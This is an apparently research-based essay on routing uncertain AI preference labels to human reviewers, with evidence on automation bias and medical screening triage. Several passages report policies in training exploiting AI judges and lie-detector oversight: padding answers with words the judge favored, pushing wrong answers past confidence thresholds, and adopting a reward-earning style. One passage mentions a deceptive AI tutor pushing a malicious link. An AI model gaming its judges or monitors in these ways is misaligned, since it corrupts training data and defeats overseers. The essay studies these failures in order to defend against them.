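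Optimizers other than training algorithms can also exploit a judge. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a program that automatically rewrote prompts raised its score by filling every explanation with meaningless text made of words that the judge favored.

### Would the threshold let them through?

None of these experiments included deferral to people, so they can't show how many of the exploited errors a reviewer would have seen, but there is good reason to expect few. In some forms of RLAIF, the reward is the labeler's own probability, so a more confident verdict gets a higher reward. Training then pushes wrong responses toward high confidence and past the deferral threshold.

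Wang used a reward of this kind, calibrated before training began. In one accepted solution, the policy added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41. The strongest judge gave the solution 0.82, enough to pass a threshold of 0.8.

A developer could take the confidence score from a separate model that plays no part in the reward. This removes the direct pressure on the score, but Zhou's results suggest it wouldn't be enough. Qwen3-14B had no part in training the 4B policy, yet it went from accepting 57% of the policy's wrong answers to accepting 77%.

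### Which errors spread to new prompts

An error matters more if the policy generalizes from it. Yue and Vance (2026) examined this in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, using 814 training runs. They trained two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer short factual questions or reply "I don't know". An accepted answer earned a reward of 1, a rejected answer 0, and "I don't know" 0.5.

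A judge's chance errors had little effect beyond the training questions. On those questions, a judge rewarded wrong answers from the policy it had trained 34 percentage points more often than other judges did, but on new questions the difference was only 3 points. The policy had memorized individual wrong answers without learning anything general from them.

A judge's systematic errors can affect a model's answers to questions outside the training set. The 750 training questions included 12 about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia, that Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly. A strict judge rejected 11 of these answers. After training, the model replied "I don't know" to 98% of the other former-state capital questions it had previously answered correctly, none of which were in the training set. It could still produce the answers, giving the right capital 94% of the time when the researchers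 blocked the words "I don't know".

To confirm the cause, Yue and Vance copied a judge's verdicts and changed only those 12. The model refused 5% of the unseen capitals when all 12 were accepted and 90% when all 12 were rejected. The Llama policy also refused most of the former-state capitals that its own judge would have accepted. Overall accuracy and the overall refusal rate didn't reveal the problem, because equally strict judging without a blind spot produced similar totals.

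This is strong evidence that a few consistent errors can matter more than many scattered ones, but it isn't a pure case of confident error. The judge gave "Rome" a 0.96 probability of being the right capital of the Roman Republic and rejected it only because the cutoff was 0.98. A loop that deferred close calls might have sent that answer to a person. Yue and Vance also used a narrow setting and didn't test whether blind spots spread the same way in open-ended writing.

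### Adding more labelers

An obvious defense is to accept a label only when several AI labelers agree on it. If three labelers each missed 20% of errors independently, all three would miss only 0.8%. In practice, language models tend to make the same errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI judges, which made the ten worth about 3.5 independent ones. The usual formula for correlated measurements gives the same figure:

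effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) = 3.5

By this formula, even a thousand such judges would be equivalent to fewer than five independent ones. Better models don't solve the problem. Hossain and colleagues found stronger dependence among the most accurate judges, even when those judges came from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also reported that more accurate models share more errors.

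Combining different types of model may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with JEV, the model that returns probabilities but no text. The language models repeated nearly all of JEV's confident errors, so passing cases from one to the other gained little. Comparing models' answers is also a limited way to find errors. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that models that share a consistent error never contradict each other about it.

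Training a policy against AI judges makes them accept more of its wrong answers. Zhou formed a panel of Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges that accepted an answer only if all three did. After the policy had trained against the Qwen judge alone, the panel accepted 55% of its wrong answers, up from 44%. Correlation between the judges' errors explains only part of that 55%. Individually, the judges accepted 91%, 57% and 92% of the wrong answers, so a panel with those rates would have accepted 47% even if their errors were independent. Training against one judge had made the wrong answers more convincing to all three. When Zhou instead trained a policy against the whole panel, the panel's acceptance of wrong answers rose from 41% to 73%.

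Yue and Vance got a similar result with a majority vote of five judges. The majority rejected 10 or 11 of the 12 training answers about former states, and the two models then refused to name 85% and 95% of the capitals they had known.

In Zhou's tests, a judge that had to write down its own answer before using the policy's accepted 1.2% of wrong answers, compared with 72% when Zhou only told it to recompute the result. This method requires a problem that has a correct answer and a judge that can find it, and it made the smallest judge slightly worse on code. A labeler could work out whether two drugs are safe to combine before reading the responses, but it couldn't do the same for a wedding toast because no single toast is correct.

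### Patches, robust losses and internal signals

Developers can also correct the labeler on the failures they find. Lyu and colleagues simulated such a patch by blocking one flaw with a rule. In two runs they blocked the flaw the policy had exploited first, which delayed exploitation by 10 steps in one run and 20 in the other before the policy exploited a different flaw. Patching makes more sense before training, starting with the flaws that have the highest exposure.

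A patched labeler can also fit the known failures too closely. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes a judge that developers adjusted until it matched 80% of the human labels on a small subset of their cases, but it matched 51.9% on the full set. Developers also can't patch a failure until somebody notices it, and deferring to humans based on the labeler's confidence makes that less likely. The usual remedy is to check accepted labels at random.

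Another defense protects the routing decision. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer*, considered an attacker who makes small changes to an input so that the system sends it to the wrong decision-maker. Their training loss counts the worst routing decision for any input x′ close to the real input x:

robust loss at x = the largest loss over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ γ

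The constant γ limits the size of the change. In practice, the method minimizes a smooth surrogate for the original objective. On a set of images in 100 classes, it raised accuracy under attack from 17.2% to 49.8% but lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 72.8% to 67.0%. At these rates, the method raises overall accuracy if an attacker has altered more than about 15% of the images.

So far, this method does little for preference labels. The tests used images and housing data, where a small change is easy to define, but a policy in training can rewrite an entire response. The method also assumes that the attack leaves each decision-maker's own answer unchanged, but the danger in preference training is that the labeler's answer is wrong.

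The labeler's internal activations, the numbers it computes while reading a text, are a more promising signal, though the evidence is still thin. They may reveal errors that its stated confidence doesn't. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues suggest training an estimator on activations to detect confident errors, but they haven't tested this on their deception transcripts. Yue and Vance trained a simple estimator of this kind on 750 labeled questions and used it to decide when a model should answer "I don't know". It did about as well as training the model with the answer key on two of three question sets, and four to six points better on the third.

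Such an estimator learns from errors that people have already labeled, so it may miss a type of error that none of the examples cover. Using the signal in training also rewards the policy for exploiting it. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) tested the use of lie detectors to oversee preference training. The smallest policy, Qwen3-0.6B, came to start nearly every response with the same word. Many of these responses were truthful, but the policy seemed to have learned a style that earned a high reward whatever the response said.

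## How reviewers judge the cases sent to them

Reviewers' accuracy depends partly on whether they see the AI's verdict, whether they know the AI was unsure, and which cases they have just judged. The calculations so far left out these effects and treated accuracy as fixed. The evidence for them comes mostly from fact-checking, image sorting and medicine, and none of the experiments below used preference pairs.

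### Automation bias and how to measure it

Suppose an AI labeler prefers butter to cool water for treating a burn, and a reviewer sees this verdict before judging the pair. A reviewer who knows cool water is right but sides with the AI shows automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion when one's own judgment or other evidence should have prevailed. Anchoring is broader, because any first answer can pull later judgments toward it, whoever gave it. The two are hard to separate in practice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes an experiment in which wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether the researchers attributed it to an AI or to a human expert.

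Following the AI can also be sensible. If a reviewer knows nothing about drug interactions and the labeler is usually right about them, relying on it is justified. The opposite mistake, under-reliance, is to reject a verdict that is right. High agreement between reviewers and the AI is therefore hard to interpret by itself. Researchers compare assisted and unassisted reviewers separately on the cases the AI got right and the cases it got wrong. If a is the AI's accuracy on the cases, then

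change in accuracy = a × (gain where the AI is right) − (1 − a) × (loss where the AI is wrong)

Suppose seeing the AI's verdict raises reviewers' accuracy by 10 points when the AI is right and lowers it by 20 points when the AI is wrong. In the example of 10,000 pairs, the AI is right on 81% of them, so showing its verdict on every pair would raise accuracy by 4.3 points. On the 3,000 deferred pairs, the AI is right only 60% of the time, so showing its verdict would lower accuracy by 2 points. Developers therefore need to test a review screen on deferred pairs, because results from ordinary pairs may not apply to them.

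Many preference pairs have no clearly right answer to score against. For those, a developer can measure conformity, which is how much more often people agree with the AI when they can see its verdict. Suppose seeing the verdict raises agreement with the AI on a pair from 50% to 58%. A majority of three reviewers would then agree with the AI 62% of the time, and the training set would record the AI's preference as a human one.

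### Ten versions of the same task

Jain and colleagues tested several ways to help workers judge the sentences their AI rater was unsure about. The rater's output consisted of search results, selected quotations from web pages (the "evidence"), reasoning about each claim, verdicts, and a confidence score. One group of workers got no help. Eight groups saw different parts of the output, and another saw a short debate, with one output for the sentence being accurate and one against. Each group had about 72 people, and nobody was in more than one. The assisted groups saw an on-screen warning that the AI could be misleading.

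These are the accuracies of individual workers on the 280 deferred sentences, of which the AI got 60.5% right:

| What workers saw | All 280 | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

The 45% follows from the other two numbers in its row. One figure caption gives the unassisted accuracy as 69.3%, but only 67.3% fits the split between right and wrong cases.

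Evidence was the only kind of help that significantly raised accuracy overall. This was one of nine comparisons, and its p-value of 0.023 would not be significant after a strict correction for multiple tests. The result is still plausible, because workers can check quotations and draw their own conclusions. The quotations may also be sound even when the AI's final verdict is wrong, which would explain why they did no harm in those cases.

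Adding reasoning and verdicts helped most where the AI was right and hurt most where it was wrong. A verdict with a confidence score also lowered accuracy where the AI was wrong, while the drop for a verdict alone was not quite statistically significant. Search results alone made little difference. Overall accuracy was lowest with the debate, at 64.9%, although the difference from no help could be due to chance. The debate screen had twice as much text as any other, and Jain and colleagues suspect that people ignored it. Every kind of help made workers slower.

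Paying for accuracy didn't solve the problem. Some workers could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their ratings right. Among workers without AI help, this bonus raised accuracy on the sentences the AI got wrong from 61.4% to 67.1%, but didn't significantly raise overall accuracy. Even with the bonus, workers who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts did worse on its errors than unassisted workers.

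### When reviewers get better

Jain and colleagues repeated the evidence condition with 264 people to get enough ratings for a majority vote, allowing earlier participants to return. Individuals were right on 75.1% of the deferred sentences and the majority on 84.5%. Routing with these ratings reached 91.3% accuracy over all the sentences, up from 89.3% with unassisted people.

Practice may account for much of that improvement. In a later wave, when the workers were more experienced, individuals without help were right on 74.1% of the deferred sentences, one point less than the group with evidence. Evidence no longer gave a significant benefit, and showing the full output with verdicts and confidence lowered accuracy to 70.0%. Routing with majority votes was about as accurate with evidence (90.5%) as without help (90.3%), and less accurate with the full output (88.9%). A developer whose reviewers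 stay for months should test the screen again after those reviewers gain experience.

### Two suggestions, or smaller questions

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues also tried showing reviewers the AI's two most likely answers to their harder questions, each with a short explanation. On the 122 test items where the AI was least confident, reviewers' individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's own 37.7%. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points, to 60.9%, where the AI's main answer was right, and by 5.3 points, to 24.6%, where it was wrong, though the smaller rise could be chance.

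The researchers call this pattern over-reliance. When the AI's main answer was wrong, people adopted an AI suggestion 61% of the time. This wouldn't count as over-reliance under the stricter test that Jain and colleagues use, because accuracy on those items didn't fall below the unassisted level. But accuracy had little room to fall, since unassisted people got only 19.3% of those items right. The result does show that the suggestions rarely helped people catch the AI's mistakes.

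Some people also seemed to anchor on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was right. The equivalent screen for a preference pair would show one argument for each response, and a developer could at least randomize their order.

In another condition, the model broke each question into subtasks, passed the ones it was unsure about to people, and assembled the final answer. This worked better than unassisted review on long reading-comprehension questions (62.5% against 37.5%), but it got every deception-detection item wrong. In one transcript, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link while chatting about gardening. The model split this case into ten subtasks about things like weeds and keeping cats away. None covered whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously, and a reviewer who sees only the model's breakdown of a problem can't correct an error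 in it.

### What the word "deferred" tells a reviewer

A reviewer can learn something from knowing that the AI deferred a case, even without seeing its prediction. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) tested this with photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti. Its 198 participants each judged whether 80 images contained an animal. The model had deferred all 80, and the researchers chose them so that its predictions were right on half. Each participant saw 20 images with no message, 20 with a note that the model had deferred, 20 with the model's prediction, and 20 with both.

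| | No mention of deferral | "The model deferred" |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction hidden | 58.4% | 61.9% |
| Prediction shown | about 56.5% | about 59% |

The bottom row follows from the averages that Bondi and colleagues report. Reviewers were more accurate when told that the model had deferred, and less accurate when shown its prediction. Showing the prediction without a deferral note lowered accuracy by 8.7 points on images the model got wrong and raised it by only 5.1 points on images the model got right. The gain was smaller because people already tended to agree with the model where it was right. Conformity to the prediction averaged 8 points, rising to 11.6 when people were unsure of their own answer and falling to 4.5 when they were confident.

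Bondi and colleagues suspect that the deferral note made people concentrate harder, but they didn't measure this. The effect may also depend on showing the note with only some images. Participants saw it on half of them and didn't know that the model had deferred them all, so an image without the note may have seemed easy. In a real review queue, every case would carry the same note, and people might soon stop noticing it. The researchers doubt that the exact pattern will hold for other data, and two experts on the Serengeti images showed a somewhat different one. A short deferral note is easy to try, but the evidence that it works comes from one experiment, which found a 3.5-point gain.

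### A queue full of similar cases

Deferral also changes the mix of cases that reviewers see. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) showed in *Too Much of the Same* that common deferral methods defer a disproportionate share of the kinds of cases that were rare in the training data. In one set of chest X-rays, only 3.2% of the training images showed a collapsed lung. When the methods deferred about 10% of all test cases, they deferred 38–48% of those showing a collapsed lung.

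The researchers then asked 226 people to sort 150 deferred pictures of galaxies into "smooth" and "not smooth". One group got an even mix, one got 90% smooth galaxies, and one got 10%. Accuracy on smooth galaxies was 72% with the even mix, 62% when they were common, and 79% when they were rare. Accuracy on the other galaxies also fell when they were common and rose when they were rare. Overall accuracy was 75% with the even mix and about 65% with either uneven mix.

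This is the reverse of a well-known problem in airport security and cancer screening, where people overlook rare targets. Pesenti and colleagues think their participants expected a balanced set and doubted themselves after giving the same answer many times, as students do after several Cs in a row on a multiple-choice test. In the uneven groups, a switch was more likely to be wrong the longer the run of identical answers before it. That analysis was exploratory, and participants got no feedback that might have corrected their expectations.

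Experts may shift their standards too. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* points out that radiologists could subconsciously change how readily they flag an image when an AI has concentrated the likely cancers in their worklist.

Showing the two responses in a preference pair in random order makes the better one equally likely to appear first or second, but it doesn't balance anything else, such as length. If the labeler is unsure mainly when a short answer is better than a long one, reviewers could choose the short answer twenty times in a row and start to wonder whether they are being unfair to the long ones.

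### Following the AI when in doubt

A reviewer can improve on both the AI's accuracy and their own without noticing a single flaw in the AI's work. Suppose a reviewer knows the answer to 40% of the deferred pairs and would guess on the rest, for an accuracy of 70%. The AI is right on 60%, including 60% of the pairs the reviewer doesn't know. If the reviewer answers what they know and copies the AI otherwise, accuracy is

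0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 76%

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, argue that this strategy of answering directly when you know and deferring when you don't may explain part of an influential result. In a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people who could question a chatbot answered hard questions better than either people or the chatbot alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed 399 of the conversations, on factual questions, and found that longer ones ended in wrong answers more often. People did best when they didn't consult the chatbot at all. This pattern fits the strategy, but harder questions also lead to longer conversations, so the data don't prove that people used it. The strategy would also stop working as questions get harder. A reviewer who knew only 10% of the answers would be right 64% of the time, and nearly all their labels would be copies of the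 AI's.

Recchia and colleagues gave 106 freelancers 48 difficult two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. Participants first stated how confident they were in each option. They then saw an answer from GPT-4, which they knew was right "most of the time, but not all of the time", and spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half also got AI-written suggestions on what to look up.

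Participants' final answers were right on 74% of the questions without the research suggestions and 73% with them, while GPT-4 was right on 75%. Their research moved them further toward right answers than toward wrong ones, but on average it also increased their confidence in the wrong answers. Several said they had found nothing that contradicted the AI. One wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". This is confirmation bias, in which people seek support for what they already believe and give too little weight to evidence against it. Giving reviewers more time to check is therefore not enough if they lack the knowledge to recognize a mistake.

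### Wrong suggestions in radiology

Expertise helps, but not reliably. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI. According to Sánchez, the first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when it was wrong |
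|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These gaps overstate the harm from wrong suggestions. The study had no readings without AI, as the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging notes, so part of each gap may come from right suggestions raising accuracy. Sánchez adds that a 30% error rate is far above that of systems in clinical use, but it isn't high for deferred preference pairs, since the labeler in the running example is wrong on 40% of them. A more important difference is that the radiologists had just seen the supposed AI get ten cases right, whereas reviewers of deferred pairs can be told that the labeler was unsure.

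In a smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers judged 20 brain scans both with and without AI. When the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable fell from 63% to 23%. For moderately experienced readers it fell from 60% to 47%, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 63%. Each group made only 30 such readings, so the evidence that very experienced readers were unaffected is weak.

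An AI can also mislead people by failing to mark something. Sánchez reports an eye-tracking study of ten British breast-screening readers. Their median sensitivity for cancers that the AI had failed to mark was 71% without AI and 39% with it. A review screen that highlights suspicious passages in a response could likewise cause reviewers to miss more mistakes in the unmarked passages.

### Losing skill

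Reviewers who rely on AI every day may also get worse at judging without it. The main evidence comes from four Polish endoscopy centers that introduced an AI system for spotting adenomas, growths that can turn into bowel cancer. Budzyń and colleagues, whose study Sánchez describes, examined 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without the AI. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of procedures in the three months before the system was introduced and 22.4% in the three months after.

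The study compared two periods without randomizing anyone, so some of the drop could be due to a change in patients or in how the centers chose which procedures to do without AI. It also can't show whether a loss of skill would last. Sánchez's search, updated in August 2026, found no other study that measured such a loss directly.

Unlike the endoscopists, the fact-checkers studied by Jain and colleagues got better at unassisted rating over successive waves. Many of them had worked without AI help or with only part of its output, and the main effect may have been practice at a new task. The endoscopists were already experts and had less to learn. A developer can't tell in advance which group its reviewers will resemble, but can check by regularly giving them some pairs to judge without AI help. Small declines take many judgments to detect. For example, detecting a fall in accuracy from 80%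 to 74% with 80% power takes about 770 independent judgments in each period.

### Remedies in the review interface

**Hiding the verdict** has the most support. Applying the accuracies of Jain and colleagues' less practiced workers to the 3,000 deferred pairs gives roughly these results for one reviewer per pair:

| What the reviewer sees | AI errors corrected, of 1,200 | Right labels overturned, of 1,800 | Net gain |
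|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 740 | 520 | 220 |
| Evidence | 770 | 370 | 400 |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 540 | 250 | 290 |

Showing reviewers the AI's verdict gives slightly more correct labels than showing nothing, because reviewers overturn fewer of its correct labels. But it leaves 200 more of the AI's errors in place, and those are the errors a policy in training can learn to exploit. A majority vote doesn't remove copied errors either, since every reviewer sees the same verdict. Showing evidence without a verdict avoids this trade-off, at least for reviewers new to the task. For a question about drug interactions, the evidence could be a passage from a medical guideline. When the case compares two wedding toasts, there is nothing to look up, so the reviewer should see only the toasts.

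If reviewers have a "don't know" button, the developer can keep the AI's label whenever they press it. This has the same benefit as letting reviewers copy the AI's verdict instead of guessing, which is the best argument for showing it to them. In the example of the reviewer who knows 40% of the answers, both methods give 76% accuracy. The button also records which pairs no person judged, so the developer can send them to an expert.

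**Requiring a first answer** before showing the AI's verdict is a compromise. Earlier research cited by Jain and colleagues, including a 2021 study by Buçinca and colleagues, found that this can reduce over-reliance. It is not a complete solution, because everyone in Recchia and colleagues' main experiment gave a first answer and still grew more confident in the AI's mistakes. That experiment had no group without a first answer, so it can't show whether the step helped. First answers also let the developer measure the verdicts' effect. If a reviewer changes eight answers from right to wrong after seeing the verdicts and six from wrong to right, the developer can see that the verdicts made the answers worse overall, and can keep the first answers as the labels.

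**Mixing in other cases** could make the queue less lopsided and show how well each reviewer is doing. Pesenti and colleagues' results suggest that a balanced queue would help, but they didn't test adding cases to an uneven one. They propose telling reviewers that the mix may be uneven, which is also untested but costs nothing. Adding one pair with a known answer for every nine deferred pairs would add 333 judgments in the example, or about $430 at $1.30 each. Some of these known pairs must be ones that the AI got wrong. Otherwise, a reviewer who can see the AI's verdicts could get a perfect score by copying them.

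Dratsch suggested other remedies to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA): showing the probability of each AI output, teaching users how the system reasons, and making them feel accountable for their decisions. The evidence so far is discouraging. Neither confidence scores nor a bonus for accuracy protected the workers in Jain and colleagues' study, although a bonus is only a rough substitute for accountability. Training has had one relevant test, a randomized trial that Sánchez describes, with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received suggestions with deliberate errors still reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered ones. The course therefore didn't prevent the harm, but the trial can't show whether it reduced the harm because there was no untrained group.

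## Evidence from medical screening and content moderation

Hospitals and online platforms use machine scores to decide how much human attention a case gets, on a much larger scale than any experiment with preference labels. The best evidence comes from breast screening, where researchers have followed hundreds of thousands of women. Content moderation is closer to preference labeling, because people often disagree about the right verdict, but the evidence is more limited.

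### Three ways to use a score

People use the phrase "AI triage" for three arrangements that differ in who could catch a confident error:

| Arrangement | Who sees a case the AI is confident about | Who could catch a confident error |
|---|---|---|
| The AI decides some cases alone | Nobody | Nobody, unless it comes to light later |
| The AI sets how many people look | One person instead of two | That one person |
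| The AI advises | Everyone who would have seen it anyway | All of them, if the advice doesn't mislead them |

Deferring preference labels belongs in the top row because accepted labels go into training without human review. None of the four main medical studies let an AI clear a real patient without human review. Two simulated this on old records, and the two in working clinics had at least one radiologist review every case.

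In Germany, Sweden and Britain, two people normally read every mammogram. Sensitivity is the share of cancers a reader catches, and specificity is the share of healthy women the reader clears. A recall is an invitation to come back for more tests.

### Decision referral on old mammograms

Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, simulated an AI that decides alone when it is confident. Their system scores each mammogram from 0 to 1. It classes exams below a lower threshold as normal and exams above an upper threshold as suspicious, and it refers the rest to a radiologist. On the data used to set the thresholds, 3% of known cancers scored below the lower one and 2% of healthy women scored above the upper one.

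The researchers then replayed the system on 2,793 cancers and 80,058 normal exams from two German sites that had played no part in its development:

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% |
| AI alone | 84.6% | 91.3% |
| Decision referral | 89.8% | 94.3% |

The AI alone had lower sensitivity and specificity than a radiologist, but the two combined did better than either on both measures, and the AI correctly cleared 63.0% of exams by itself. When the lower threshold was instead set to let 5% of cancers through and the upper threshold was strict, the AI cleared 73.8% of exams, specificity rose by 2.5 points, and sensitivity was about the same as a radiologist's.

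The study's main weakness is that its data included only cancers that screening had found, which left out any tumor that both original readers overlooked. The AI got no credit for spotting such tumors and no penalty for missing them. A test of an AI labeler against existing human verdicts has the same limitation. The simulation also assumed that radiologists would judge the referred exams just as they had originally. Vara, the company that makes the system, paid for the study.

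### Learning where clinicians do better

*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) presents CoDoC, a system that also decides when to hand a case to a clinician, but takes the clinician's accuracy into account. Hospitals usually can't alter a medical AI they have bought, so CoDoC uses only the AI's confidence score. It estimates from past cases with known outcomes how often the AI and the clinicians are right at each score, and defers to the clinicians at the scores where they do better. This is close to the optimal rule from the theory of deferral, except that CoDoC uses only the score and not the image.

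These estimates are erratic when there are few past cases. CoDoC smooths them, so that a case with a score of 0.62 also counts toward the estimates at 0.60 and 0.65. The smoothing helped when there were fewer than about 1,000 cases to learn from. With large datasets, a plain search for the best thresholds did nearly as well.

The British test covered 25,856 women, 414 of whom had a confirmed cancer within 39 months. That includes cancers that screening had missed, which is why the sensitivities are lower than in the German simulation:

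| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Two readers, with a third opinion if needed | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| CoDoC, set to find more cancers | 71.0% | 95.1% |
| CoDoC, set to raise fewer false alarms | 68.3% | 96.9% |

With the settings in the bottom row, the average number of human readings per woman fell from 2.1 to 0.7. The settings that find more cancers are less clearly an improvement, because they lower specificity by one percentage point. The researchers counted any drop of less than five points as no worse, but nearly everyone screened is healthy, so a one-point drop means about ten more false alarms per 1,000 women.

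Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC with five commercial systems that look for signs of tuberculosis, using chest X-rays of 23,954 people in Dhaka and a laboratory test as the standard. All five systems were more accurate than the radiologists. Deferral still raised specificity by 1.7 to 5.0 points for three of them. The most useful result for other fields is that it did not help the two strongest.

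To find out whether a better rule would have helped those two, the researchers fitted CoDoC directly to the test cases and let it defer in up to ten separate ranges of confidence scores. Even with these advantages, it was hardly better than the AI alone, so no rule based only on those scores could have produced a worthwhile gain.

### When radiologists still see every mammogram

The largest study in working clinics is PRAIM, which Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) describe in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. It covered 461,818 women at 12 German sites and used a later version of Vara's system. Radiologists read every exam, so the AI only advised them. The AI tagged a little over half of the exams as normal. It also had a "safety net", an alert that appeared only after a radiologist had marked an exam as unsuspicious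 that the AI had rated highly suspicious.

Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7–30.8%). The recall rate was about the same, at 37.4 per 1,000 with the AI and 38.3 without it. The safety net appeared 2,233 times. Radiologists changed their minds in 1,077 of those cases, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Only later follow-up can show whether they were right to reject the other 1,156 alerts.

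The size of the gain depends a good deal on statistical adjustment, because the study did not assign women to the two groups at random. Radiologists chose whether to use the AI software for each exam, and some used it for exams already tagged normal and switched to their usual software for the rest. The raw detection rates were 6.4 and 6.0 per 1,000. The researchers changed their analysis plan and adjusted for who read the exam and how the AI had classed it. Several checks supported the adjustment, including a test of a fake intervention, which correctly showed almost no effect, but a randomized trial would be more convincing.

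Of the one extra cancer found per 1,000 women, 0.6 were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells still confined to the milk ducts. Some of these would never have caused harm, so finding more cancers also does not necessarily mean making fewer mistakes.

PRAIM comes closest to testing deferral in a calculation that Eisemann and colleagues made after the study, which assumed that nobody had read the exams the AI had tagged normal. The detection rate would still have been 16.7% above the control group's, with 56.7% less reading. In the AI group, radiologists had found only 20 cancers among the 154,891 exams tagged normal, or about one in 7,700.

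That count leaves out cancers that the AI and the radiologists both missed. The tag may also have lowered the count by making radiologists less alert. Radiologists working without the AI software found cancers at nearly twice the rate, 25 among 107,164 exams that the AI had classed as normal. But chance could explain a difference this small, and radiologists in both groups sent about 5% of these exams to a joint review.

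### One reader or two

MASAI, a Swedish trial, randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with AI or standard double reading. It mainly tested using an AI score to set how many radiologists read each exam. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, a Norwegian study of the same software, describes the rule, under which one radiologist read exams scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10. The AI also helped radiologists find suspicious areas, so the trial can't separate the effect of that help from the effect of changing the number of readers.

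Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Their main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. Most missed cases are found this way. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or about 82 cases against 93. The ratio was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had set 20% as the largest increase they would accept, so the result narrowly rules out a larger increase but doesn't establish a decrease.

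Sensitivity rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, with specificity unchanged at 98.5%. The detection rates, which *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* gives as 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 5.0 without, explain where the increase came from:

sensitivity = found at screening / (found at screening + interval cancers)

With AI, sensitivity is 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5%. If the rate of interval cancers had stayed at 1.76, sensitivity would still have reached 78.4%. About two-thirds of the improvement therefore comes from finding more cancers at screening, which would raise sensitivity even if some of those cancers were harmless. But sensitivity also rose for invasive cancers alone, so harmless cancers are unlikely to fully explain the improvement. Radiologists also did 44% less reading with AI.

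Some interval cancers aren't anyone's mistake, because the tumor grew between screenings. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) had radiologists re-examine the earlier mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. Even in hindsight, the radiologists saw no sign of cancer in 82 of them. This matters less in a randomized trial, where tumors that grew between screenings should be about equally common in both groups, so a difference in interval cancers can still reveal extra mistakes.

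The signal is also slow. MASAI enrolled its last participants in December 2022 and published this result in January 2026.

### New clinics, machines and software

The AI in the German simulation did well at two new sites with its thresholds unchanged. But those sites belonged to the same national program and used machines from the same manufacturers, and larger changes have caused problems.

Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, first tested Google's mammography AI on old exams from 115,973 British women. It caught 54.1% of cancers that came to light within 39 months, while the first human reader had caught 43.7%, and its specificity was slightly lower. They then ran it at 12 London sites without showing its output to the radiologists. The initial threshold came from historical exams, and after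 about two weeks they raised it:

| | AI would recall | First reader would recall |
|---|---|---|
| Service 1, original threshold | 11.3% | 3.8% |
| Service 1, new threshold | 6.7% | 4.7% |
| Service 2, original threshold | 12.3% | 5.3% |
| Service 2, new threshold | 10% | 4.7% |

The AI still ranked the new exams as well as the old ones, with an AUROC of 0.98 for single breasts on both. The problem was the threshold. Moving it was enough to bring Service 1 within the target of two points above the human reader, but Service 2 was still well outside the target.

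New equipment was one likely cause. In the older data, the AI recalled 10.9% of women examined on a newer Hologic machine and 6.3% of those examined on its predecessor. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* points out that most studies test an AI at one site with one kind of machine, so they can't detect differences between machines.

Kelly and colleagues noticed the shift quickly because a recall rate is visible immediately, before anyone knows who has cancer. An AI labeler has no equivalent rate, since it picks one response from every pair. Its coverage is visible, but can stay the same when the disagreement rate changes.

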